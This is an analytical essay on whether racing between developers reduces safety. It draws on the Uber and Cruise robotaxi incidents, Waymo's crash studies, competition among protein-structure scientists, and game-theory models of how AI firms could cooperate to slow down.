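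A lead of months could be enough to win the market if customers signed long contracts or the leader used that time to secure something scarce. To extend its lead, the leader would need a further advantage. It could keep its best model for its own researchers, so that rivals could neither use it nor learn from it, or spend its extra revenue on more computing power.

The lead would also shrink because researchers carry ideas to new employers and followers can buy access to the leader's model for use in their own research. Followers can also train a model on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it evidently considers copying a threat. A laboratory that keeps its best model private prevents such copying but gives up the revenue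 from selling it.

Research may also be hard to speed up. If AI does 40 percent of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, a 100-day project still takes 64 days. The remaining work could include experiments that need scarce computing power and decisions that people reserve for themselves. AI would have to speed up more than 55 percent of the work tenfold to make research twice as fast. Discoveries may also become harder to make as the field advances, which would use up some of the extra effort.

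### The evidence so far

Growth in Epoch AI's index of AI progress accelerated by about 90 percent in April 2024. Epoch AI linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Human researchers could have produced that acceleration without help from AI.

More recently, Epoch AI examined the code behind Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found that the share of working days on which contributors added very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later. Epoch read this as a sign that AI was helping. However, the code belongs to one product, and writing more of it is not the same as finding better ways to train models. OpenAI has also classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" level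 for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. That classification is a judgement of the model's capabilities and doesn't measure how much research has sped up.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a longer record of how well the company's models predict the next word of a text before any specialised training. By Parekh's reading of the chart, the score improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years together. Such a jump would be expected if AI had begun to speed up research, but a large increase in computing power or one good idea could also have caused it. The measure also comes from a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

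Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A rough calculation from Epoch's index also shows a smaller acceleration. The top score rose by about 1.3 points a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and by about 1.8 points a month from then until the tie at 174 in late November. That is an increase of around 40 percent, though it depends on the dates chosen and on Epoch's revisions to the scores. AI may still be speeding up progress by less than a factor of two, and that effect may grow.

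The tie at 174 is better evidence about racing, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models heavily and neither had pulled away from the other. One company could still have been ahead, since the public scores leave out unreleased models. On Pachocki's measure, an unreleased OpenAI model improved on GPT-6.2 Astra by more than GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside the companies can say whether Anthropic had a similar model.

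Developers could race because they believe the feedback argument, even if it is wrong. But in 2026 several of them paused some of their work and called for the whole industry to slow down, so the belief has not made restraint impossible.

### What to watch

If the gap between companies widened over several generations of models, that would be the clearest sign that being ahead had begun to help the leader get further ahead. Researchers would have to measure the gap between companies rather than between individual models, and include models used only internally, which outside evaluators could do if they had access to them. If progress sped up but the second-placed company still reached each level of capability about as long after the leader as before, the lead would be growing in capability but not in time.

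It would also help to know how much of any acceleration comes from AI. A laboratory could test this by assigning similar projects to teams with and without its newest models, giving each team the same computing power, and comparing how long they take to reach a given result. Counting the lines of code that AI writes cannot measure this.

Better figures on profit should arrive soon, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and must now publish regular accounts. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. The most useful figure would be how much Anthropic's existing customers spend in a quarter when a rival clearly has the better model. If they stay and keep paying the same prices, Anthropic has an advantage that outlasts its technical lead. If they leave within weeks, each developer has to win the market again with every new model, and the reward for being first lasts only about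 as long as the developer's model ranks first on the index.

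## Whether racing has cost safety

Constant competition gives developers a reason to hurry, but the claim that hurrying reduces safety is only an assumption in the models of hasty deployment. Accident investigations offer some evidence, although investigators usually examine how a company failed and rarely ask whether its managers were worried about a rival. Official records describe in detail the serious failures of two self-driving companies, Uber and Cruise.

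### Uber and the crash in Tempe

Uber's leaders believed they were in a race. In 2017 Waymo sued Uber, accusing it of using trade secrets that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken from Google. Levandowski had left Google in January 2016 and founded a start-up, which Uber bought a few months later for $680 million, according to CBS News. At the trial in February 2018, Waymo's lawyer showed the jury a text from Levandowski to Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that read "I just see this as a race and we need to win", as quoted in ABS-CBN's *Uber vs Google*. Kalanick had agreed by text with Levandowski's remark that "second place is first loser", according to the Associated Press (2018).

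According to Levine and Somerville, Kalanick had said that Uber's survival depended on self-driving cars, and it bothered him that Uber was behind Waymo. He had some reason to worry, because a rival that didn't have to pay drivers might charge less than Uber could. In another text, Levandowski proposed that they "take all the shortcuts we can find".

These texts are weaker evidence about safety than they seem. Waymo's lawyers chose them to support a claim of theft, and the "shortcuts" may have meant copying technology rather than skipping tests. The lawyers also told the jury that Kalanick had put winning above obeying the law, according to The Drive's *uber and waymo lawyers hurl accusations in opening statements*. This was an opponent's accusation, however, and the companies settled before a verdict. Uber had earlier wanted to work with Google, according to a 2015 email cited in IEEE Spectrum's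 *Travis Kalanick’s and Anthony Levandowski’s Texts Tell the Tale*. Kalanick and Levandowski had both lost their jobs at Uber by the end of June 2017, nearly nine months before the crash.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

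The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, and at other moments as an unknown object or a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it could not work out where she was going. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and to rely on the driver instead. The driver was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

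The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system, but Uber had turned it off during automated driving because its radar and the radar in Uber's driving system interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager responsible only for safety. Over 11 months it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, but it seldom checked the videos that would have shown how common phone use was.

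The NTSB did not name competition as a cause, but it criticised one decision that is clearly connected to the speed of testing. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record how the system behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this let it run more test cars and that a new tablet had made the recording easier. Uber's 254 operators in Tempe could staff at most 127 cars in pairs or 254 alone, so the change could double the amount of testing for the same wages. But a company with no rivals might also have made the change to save money.

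Journalists found more direct signs of haste. A few days after the crash, the New York Times reported that Uber's engineers had been under pressure to start a driverless service by the end of 2018 and to impress senior executives. Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles in California. The companies drove on different roads and counted interventions differently, but the gap was so large that Uber was almost certainly far behind. Players in the race experiment described earlier took more risks in that position. According to The Information, Uber manager Robbie Miller had warned executives five days before the crash that a test car had been damaged nearly every other day in February.

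Uber could have fixed the failed safeguards quickly. Within nine months, it had put a second person back in each car, stopped the radars from interfering and let the software brake whenever it detected an emergency. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. The official record is consistent with two explanations. A supporter of the racing argument can say that only a company desperate for time would have refused so short a delay. A sceptic can say that precautions that took so little time would have been worth taking even in a race, so their absence points to bad management.

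### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was expanding quickly in 2023. General Motors had told investors that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year in revenue by 2030, and Cruise was preparing or running services in several cities besides San Francisco. In August, California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet because one of its cars had collided with a fire engine.

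On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her too, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. None of the employees at the meetings mentioned it. They planned to rely on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented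 information about them.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive the regulators. A year later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted to filing a false report that left out the dragging.

Cruise agreed to pay fines of about $2.1 million, or about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the company. This included $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, $500,000 under the agreement with prosecutors and $112,500 to the state's utilities commission. Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and about a quarter of its employees lost their jobs. When General Motors ended the robotaxi programme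 in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market.

The evidence that competition contributed comes mostly from people inside the company. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that they blamed a culture, led by the chief executive, that put speed ahead of safety. They said he wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its smaller rival, Lyft. The company's fast expansion and ambitious revenue target support their account, although insiders of a failing company have reasons to blame its leader.

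The crash itself is harder to attribute to racing. Another driver caused the first collision, and the sequence that followed was very unusual, so more months of testing might not have included a person trapped under a car. Cruise's silence afterwards didn't save any development time either. Cruise stood to lose its permits if regulators thought its cars were dangerous, and a company with no rival would also have wanted to keep them. Competition probably made losing them a worse prospect, since Waymo was ready to carry the same passengers.

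Waymo and Cruise received permission to expand in San Francisco on the same day and wanted the same market, so competition alone cannot explain why Cruise failed and Waymo did not. Uber and Cruise are also poor evidence of how often rushing causes harm, because they were investigated after accidents, and a company that rushed but had no accident would have left no such record.

### Injuries involving Waymo's cars

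Waymo's record is good evidence that a company can race without its cars becoming more dangerous than human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared the two in a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Waymo paid for the study, and its employees wrote it.

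Researchers compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, and adjusted for Waymo driving more in some parts of each city than in others. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96 percent fewer |
| Injury crashes involving pedestrians | 92 percent fewer |
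| Injury crashes involving cyclists | 82 percent fewer |
| Injury crashes involving motorcyclists | 82 percent fewer |
| Crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths | 85 percent fewer |

The last figure is the least certain because serious crashes are rare. The data were consistent with a reduction of 39 to 99 percent. The comparison also depends on knowing how often human drivers crash, and many minor crashes never reach the police. But if the true human rate for pedestrian injuries were a third lower than the researchers assumed, Waymo's rate would still be 88 percent below it.

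Insurance claims, which depend more on who was to blame, also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars led to two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo had a stake in that result too, but federal rules require it to report its crashes, so outsiders can check many of its figures.

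These studies compare Waymo with human drivers, but judging whether racing has cost safety requires comparing Waymo with how it would have acted without rivals. It might have moved more slowly and been even safer. Its good record could also come from Alphabet's money, which lets it test for longer than a poorer company could. The miles studied also did not include regular passenger service on freeways, where Waymo later had trouble with construction zones.

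### Federal investigations of Waymo and Tesla

Waymo's failures have often involved situations that human drivers handle easily. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes because they misjudged how it would move while being towed. Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars. It issued two more recalls over the next year and a half, after one car hit a telephone pole and others ran into gates and chains. Such recalls are usually software updates, so the number of cars recalled is a poor measure of how serious the problem was.

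Waymo's response to its problems with school buses is better evidence of how it weighed safety against service. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin then counted 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses, including some after a software update meant to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, and in December it recalled more than 3,000 cars for another update.

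Waymo could have avoided the risk by pausing service in one city for a few hours a day. It may have refused because Tesla was also selling rides in Austin, because it wanted the fares, or because it believed its cars were still safer than the human drivers who would replace them. Waymo has not published the internal discussions that would show why it refused.

Investigations became more common as Waymo grew, but incidents per mile are a better measure of whether it was growing carelessly. Waymo drove 56.7 million driverless miles before the Kusano study ended and about 213 million in the 17 months after. With no change in safety, a kind of incident that happens once in 10 million miles would have happened about six times in the first period and 21 times in the second.

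Investigations of Tesla have mainly concerned software that its customers must supervise. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that ran red lights. Drivers were responsible for watching the road in those cars, so the reports don't show how Tesla's robotaxis behave without a driver.

Tesla's robotaxis had driven too few miles to judge their safety. Waymo's researchers estimate that human drivers in its cities have roughly three or four injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had six or seven over the nearly 2 million miles that Tesla's cars had driven without a driver. A service twice as safe would have had about three, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential during the service's first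 months, which made it harder for outsiders to tell who had been at fault.

A better test would use the dates when a competitor arrived. Researchers could compare the change in Waymo's crashes per mile in Austin after Tesla launched there in June 2025 with the change over the same period in a city Tesla had not entered. If Waymo's record worsened only in Austin, competition would be a likely cause.

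### Protein structures

Economists have made this kind of comparison in biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who compete to be first to publish a protein's three-dimensional shape. Scientists usually find the shape by growing crystals of the protein, passing X-rays through them and building a model that fits the resulting pattern. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records when they collected the X-ray data, when they submitted the structure and the structure's quality.

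The archive's measures of quality don't depend on how interesting the protein is. Hill and Stein combined three of them into one score. The first is resolution, or how fine a detail the X-ray data can show. The second is how well the finished model predicts data that the researchers who built it had set aside. The third is the share of the protein chain bent at angles that real proteins rarely adopt.

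Competition was harder to measure, because scientists keep their projects secret and may rush for fear of a rival who does not exist. Hill and Stein therefore estimated how attractive each protein would have looked before anyone solved its structure. They used facts such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other researchers would cite the structure, and called this prediction the project's potential. It explained only about 18 percent of the variation in actual citations, but that was enough to separate promising proteins from obscure ones.

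The study covered 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 percent more likely than those at the 10th to have two teams racing to publish. University and company scientists finished the 90th-percentile structures about two and a half months sooner than the 10th-percentile ones, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

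Hill and Stein tested whether promising proteins were harder to solve by adjusting for protein size, since larger structures are harder to work out. The effect on quality shrank by only about a tenth. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap was still about half a standard deviation, so careless scientists choosing popular proteins could not account for all of it. The difference in speed was smaller in this comparison and no longer statistically significant.

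Hill and Stein's most persuasive evidence comes from structural genomics groups, which had less reason to race. These groups received public money to map a wide range of proteins, and they published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists. If promising proteins had lower-quality structures only because they were harder to work on, quality should have fallen just as much in these groups. Hill and Stein's estimates imply the following differences between the more and less promising structures.

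| | Most scientists | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a promising structure | About two and a half months less | Nearly two months more |
| Quality of a promising structure | 0.65 standard deviations lower | 0.26 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two groups, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 35th percentile. The decline within the structural genomics groups could mean that promising proteins are somewhat harder, or that these groups also care a little about being first.

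Hill and Stein then tested in an experiment whether fear of a rival alone would make scientists hurry. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, telling some that a competitor was very likely to be working on the same thing and others that this was very unlikely. Those who expected a competitor planned to finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 for the rest. They also planned fewer checks, but only by 3.4 percent overall. The drops were larger, at 5 to 10 percent, for repeating key experiments and adding new ones. A survey of more than 8,000 scientists found similar effects in most other fields.

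The biologists may have expected to save most of those six months by working harder or attempting less. People may also be unwilling to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip checks. But the experiment gives a reason not to treat speed as a measure of carelessness, since the time the biologists planned to take changed a lot while the checking they planned to do changed little.

Drug designers generally need structures with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or finer (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and about 35 percent of those from scientists outside the structural genomics groups did not meet that standard. Other teams later improved many of the poor structures, closing about three-quarters of the quality gap, but this took about three years on average and usually required new crystals. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6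 billion since 1971, assuming each structure cost $120,000.

That estimate does not subtract the benefit of having a rough structure sooner, and a scientist who only wants to know what a protein does may not need a better one. The study supports the claim that competition can make people do worse work, but in a field where no regulator had to approve the results and mistakes seldom hurt anyone. Drug companies and robotaxi operators face stronger penalties for mistakes, which may offset some of the pressure to rush.

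### How much scientists lose by coming second

The reward for finishing first was modest in races to determine protein structures. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races in which separate teams had submitted the same structure before either knew of the other's result. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning one, which gave it 44 percent of the pair's combined citations.

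As with drugs, the length of the lead mattered. Teams that published within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost half. Reputation also mattered. A well-known laboratory received 65 percent of the citations when it beat an obscure one, but an obscure laboratory received only 46 percent when it beat a well-known one. A strong reputation therefore helped much as a large drug company's sales force did, and could be worth more than being first.

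Scientists on losing teams received about 20 percent fewer citations for their later work and were 6 percent less likely to still be submitting structures five years later. These estimates cover only teams that had already finished, and teams that gave up earlier may have lost more.

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists about what they expected to happen if they lost.

| | What scientists expected | All projects | Projects most like the survey example |
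|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27 percent | 3 percent | 8 percent |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59 percent | 21 percent | 14 percent |
| Chance of still publishing | 67 percent | 85 percent | 98 percent |

Scientists overestimated both the chance of losing a race and the share of citations they would lose if they did. They put the chance at 27 percent and the loss at 59 percent, which together imply that a finished project would lose about 16 percent of its citations on average. In the projects most like the survey example, the average loss was about 1 percent. Part of the gap may come from Hill and Stein's definition of a race, which left out rival papers on related questions that scientists might also worry about.

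The scientists' answers imply that the first team would get about 71 percent of the citations, but it actually got 56 percent. An error of this size could start a race that would not otherwise happen. In Choi and colleagues' model, only the share above one half counts, so going first seems three and a half times as valuable with an expected share of 71 percent as with 56 percent. In the two-firm robotaxi example, launching early was worthwhile only if the first firm's share was above 56 percent. Firms that expected 71 percent when the true share was 56 percent would therefore race for an advantage that was not worth the risk.

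This is the best evidence that people can race for a prize much smaller than they think. It also supports the defenders' reply that belief in a prize is enough to start a race. The survey experiment showed that scientists plan to work faster when they expect a rival, and the other survey showed that they overestimate the harm of losing. But neither tested whether scientists who overestimate it more also do worse work, or whether telling them the true figures would slow them down. A researcher could test the second point cheaply by giving the figures to half of a group of scientists and comparing the quality of the two halves' next structures.

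Robotaxi and drug executives may estimate the value of winning a race better than scientists do, because they have analysts and sales data. But their estimates may also be worse, because leaders of a new industry have seldom seen a race end, while a structural biologist might see several end in a career.

### Drug and vaccine trials

There is much less evidence from clinical trials. Hill and Stein mention one possible example, AstraZeneca's 2020 COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which some participants accidentally received half a dose. They think extreme time pressure likely caused the error. That pressure probably didn't come from a large prize for being first, because AstraZeneca had promised to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic. The company would have had good reason to hurry even without a competitor, because people were dying.

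Russia offers a clearer case of cutting tests to be first. In August 2020, it became the first country to register a COVID-19 vaccine, after trials in only 76 people, and named it Sputnik V after the first satellite in space. The need for approval did not restrain the developers, because the government that granted it also wanted to be first. The developers later reported an efficacy of about 92 percent in a large trial, though outside researchers questioned the data.

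American regulators required large trials and about two months of safety data after vaccination before authorising a Covid-19 vaccine. Although Moderna was competing closely with Pfizer, it slowed recruitment to its trial in September 2020 to include more people from ethnic minorities. Pfizer received authorisation on December 11 and Moderna a week later. Moderna still earned billions of dollars from its vaccine, so it lost little by coming second.

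Deadlines can also cause haste. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding is right, hurried reviews can let dangerous drugs through even when the reviewers have no rival. A study of racing therefore has to separate competition from other causes of haste, which is very difficult when there is a pandemic or a political deadline.

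Researchers could measure the effect in drug development by copying Hill and Stein's method. They could compare trials of drugs for crowded and uncrowded biological targets, looking at how many patients each company enrolled, how long it followed them and how often regulators later added serious warnings. Trials run by public agencies and charities could serve as the comparison group if they tested similar drugs. However, companies chasing a crowded target can learn from each other's results, so they might legitimately need less testing.

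### A study of AI developers

Most of the evidence on AI developers comes from insiders. In April 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. People involved blamed the pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both accounts could be true, so we can't tell from testing time alone whether racing has reduced safety. Suppose a model has 64 serious faults before testing. If testers find a quarter of the remaining faults each week, about six are left after eight weeks. If better tools let them find half each week, only four are left after four weeks, and the developer releases a safer model after half the testing time.

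A useful study would need a measure of quality that developers cannot influence, as Hill and Stein had with X-ray data. Outside testers could spend the same number of hours on every major model after its release, if possible without knowing who made it, and count the serious faults they found. Developers would also have to reveal which tests they had planned, which they finished and which they cancelled.

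The researchers would then need to know when each developer felt most threatened. They could study a rival's unexpected release, which would increase the pressure on developers in the middle of testing. If those developers cancelled more planned tests than developers that were not about to release anything, and their models had more faults, competition would be the likely reason. Releases announced in advance would be less useful, since developers might already have changed their plans.

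A comparison group would be harder to find. More capable models may attract more competition and also be harder to make safe, just as promising proteins might have been harder to solve. Researchers could compare the models developers sell with similarly capable models they build only for their own research or for a government customer with no other supplier. If safety falls as capability rises in both groups, difficulty is the better explanation, but if it falls only in the models for sale, competition is the better explanation.

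There are only a few leading developers, and their decisions affect one another, so even a careful study might need several years of releases to reach a firm conclusion. A survey experiment would be quicker. Researchers could ask engineers and managers at each company how long they would test a model, after telling half of them that a rival would release a similar one within a month. They could also ask what share of customers the company would lose by launching a month late, and compare the answers with the share lost after past delays. If staff greatly overestimated the loss, as the structural biologists did, showing them the true figures might reduce the pressure to hurry without any new rule.

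## When rivals can cooperate on safety

As in the robotaxi example, two firms can both launch early even though both would earn more if they both finished their tests. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. All the firms would be better off if they all developed their products responsibly, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, and the firms can still compete over everything else.

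Their argument depends on how much a developer gains by being first. They accept that being first is sometimes worth nothing, and say their paper analyzes pessimistic cases, where there is "at least a moderate first mover advantage". Where the advantage is weaker, they expect less of a race to the bottom, because developers gain less from speed.

### Trust and the size of the prize

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely.

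| Factor | What it means for a firm |
|---|---|
| High trust | It thinks its rival will probably cooperate |
| Shared upside | It gains a lot if both cooperate |
| Low exposure | It loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not |
| Low advantage | It gains little by exploiting a rival that cooperates |
| Shared downside | It loses a lot if neither cooperates |

A bigger prize for launching first increases both a firm's advantage (what it can win by launching alone) and its exposure (what it loses if its rival launches alone).

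A small change to the robotaxi example shows how this affects trust. Suppose that passengers use robotaxis more if both firms finish testing, so the total profit in the city rises from 100 to 130 and each firm earns 65. Everything else stays the same. If a firm thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, and the first mover's share is *s* percent, it earns more by cooperating when

*p* > (*s* − 56) ÷ 15.

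With a first-mover share of 60 percent, a firm has reason to cooperate if it is at least 27 percent sure that its rival will too. At 70 percent it needs to be 93 percent sure, and at 71 percent or more it has no reason to cooperate even if it trusts its rival completely. Structural biologists expected the winner of a race to get 71 percent of the citations, but the true figure was 56 percent. Correcting a mistake of that size could make cooperation possible. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, along with joint safety research, more outside scrutiny and rewards for high standards.

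Firms that compete repeatedly can also punish each other for launching early. In the original example, with a first-mover share of 70 percent, a firm gains 14 by launching early while its rival finishes testing. If the rival responds by launching early in every later city, the first firm loses 6 in each of them. The first firm therefore loses more than it gains if both firms expect to compete in at least three more cities and don't know which will be the last. The threat of punishment fails when one victory could end the competition. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a game that firms play only once.

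They also admit that dividing firms into those that cooperate and those that cheat is too simple. Safety work comes in degrees, a firm may neglect it without meaning to, and its rivals may not be able to tell.

### Slowing down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to improve its technology, at a speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls.

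A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's technology is above the level that safety research can handle. During that time it can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as the technology gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrinks at a rate *β* as its rival's does. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. If both race at full speed, their profits grow at *α* − *β* a year. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they run no risk. Pacing is at least as profitable as racing for both firms when

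effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The effective hazard is the constant yearly risk that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk. The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing.

For example, suppose that safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, so *g* is 0.5, and *α* − *β* is 0.1 a year. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5 percent a year. Below that level of risk, these firms would still rather race. A constant risk of 5 percent a year means about a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

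A second threshold, (1 − *g*)*α*, determines whether racing can persist. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, this threshold is 15 percent a year.

| Effective hazard in the example | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | The firms race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| 5 to 15 percent a year | The firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 15 percent a year | The firms can pace, but racing in all circumstances no longer makes sense |

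Between the two thresholds, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down on its own. If its rival always races, that rival soon catches up and makes the technology dangerous again, so the firm that slowed down has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns about 1.5 percent less than one that never slows.

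A bigger reward for being ahead widens this middle range. If *α* were 0.15 and *β* 0.05, the firms would still want to pace above 5 percent, but constant racing would stop making sense above 7.5 percent instead of 15. Both firms are more likely to get stuck in a race neither wants when each firm's progress takes more from its rival.

Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If *g* rose to 0.8 in the main example and the risk stayed constant, the two thresholds would fall to 2 and 6 percent. Patience also helps, because the risk may be greatest late in the race. But if firms wait until their technology is far ahead of safety research, a pause would have to last so long that they would prefer to keep racing.

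### Hidden progress

Firms can respond to a rival's cheating only once they see it, and AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that see each other's progress after a delay. A firm can then break the agreement and race until its rival finds out. With *g* at 0.5, a six-month delay gives the cheating firm a lasting lead equal to three months of development at full speed.

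Pacing survives between the two thresholds only if the delay is short enough. Suppose the risk is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety research, firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies that firms could keep pacing with a delay of up to about a year if the risk is 6 percent a year, or about six months if it is 5.5 percent. Outside evaluators based at each company could shorten the delay by reporting the company's progress.

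The model has only two firms, and its safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. Real AI companies do much of the safety research themselves, so a pause could speed it up if they reassigned staff to it, or slow it down if they needed more capable models to study. The model's shared catastrophe, like those in the earlier models, is also a poor fit for robotaxis and drugs.

### Promises with penalties

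Some firms might agree to work safely if breaking the promise carried a penalty. Han and colleagues simulated teams racing for a large prize. Teams that skip precautions move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Before they start, two teams can promise each other to work safely, and the promise holds only if both make it. If a team then breaks its promise, either the other team or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. Teams that refuse to promise face no penalty.

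If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Below 33 percent, the teams do best as a group by skipping precautions. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would do best as a group by working safely, but each is tempted to skip precautions. Above 78 percent, they tend to work safely without any agreement.

In the lowest range, penalising every unsafe team can discourage worthwhile risks. When promises were voluntary, teams could still take those risks by declining to promise. In much of the middle range, promises also reduced unsafe behaviour when penalties were not very efficient. Teams willing to promise skipped precautions when they met a team that refused, so refusing to promise gave no team a lead. Some teams broke their promises where penalties were weak.

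The case for letting teams opt out depends on counting only the teams' own gains and losses. A robotaxi company that opted out would still drive among pedestrians, who had no part in the decision.

Other industries have tried voluntary promises. In 1988 the American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in 2013 that plants owned by members released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation. Askell and colleagues suggest that this is because the institute has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose penalties. The institute's members also had little to gain by beating each other, since most were regional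 monopolies when they founded it in 1979.

### Shared standards in driving

Robotaxi companies have cooperated most easily on matters that don't decide who wins. In 2019 Ford, General Motors and Toyota joined the engineering society SAE International in founding the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. Its first recommendations, published that November, covered how to choose, train and supervise safety drivers, all areas where Uber had failed in Tempe. A company gives away very little by sharing such advice. But the recommendations are voluntary, and the consortium cannot take a careless company off the road.

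A voluntary standard can still help a regulator that has this power. UL 4600, published in 2020, sets out what should go into the kind of safety case that California now requires. Federal rules have also required companies to report crashes since 2021, so rivals can learn from each other's accidents without trusting each other.

Companies share less of what gives them a lead. Waymo has published samples of its sensor data for researchers to study since 2019, but the data's licence bars commercial use, so a competitor cannot lawfully build a robotaxi business on them.

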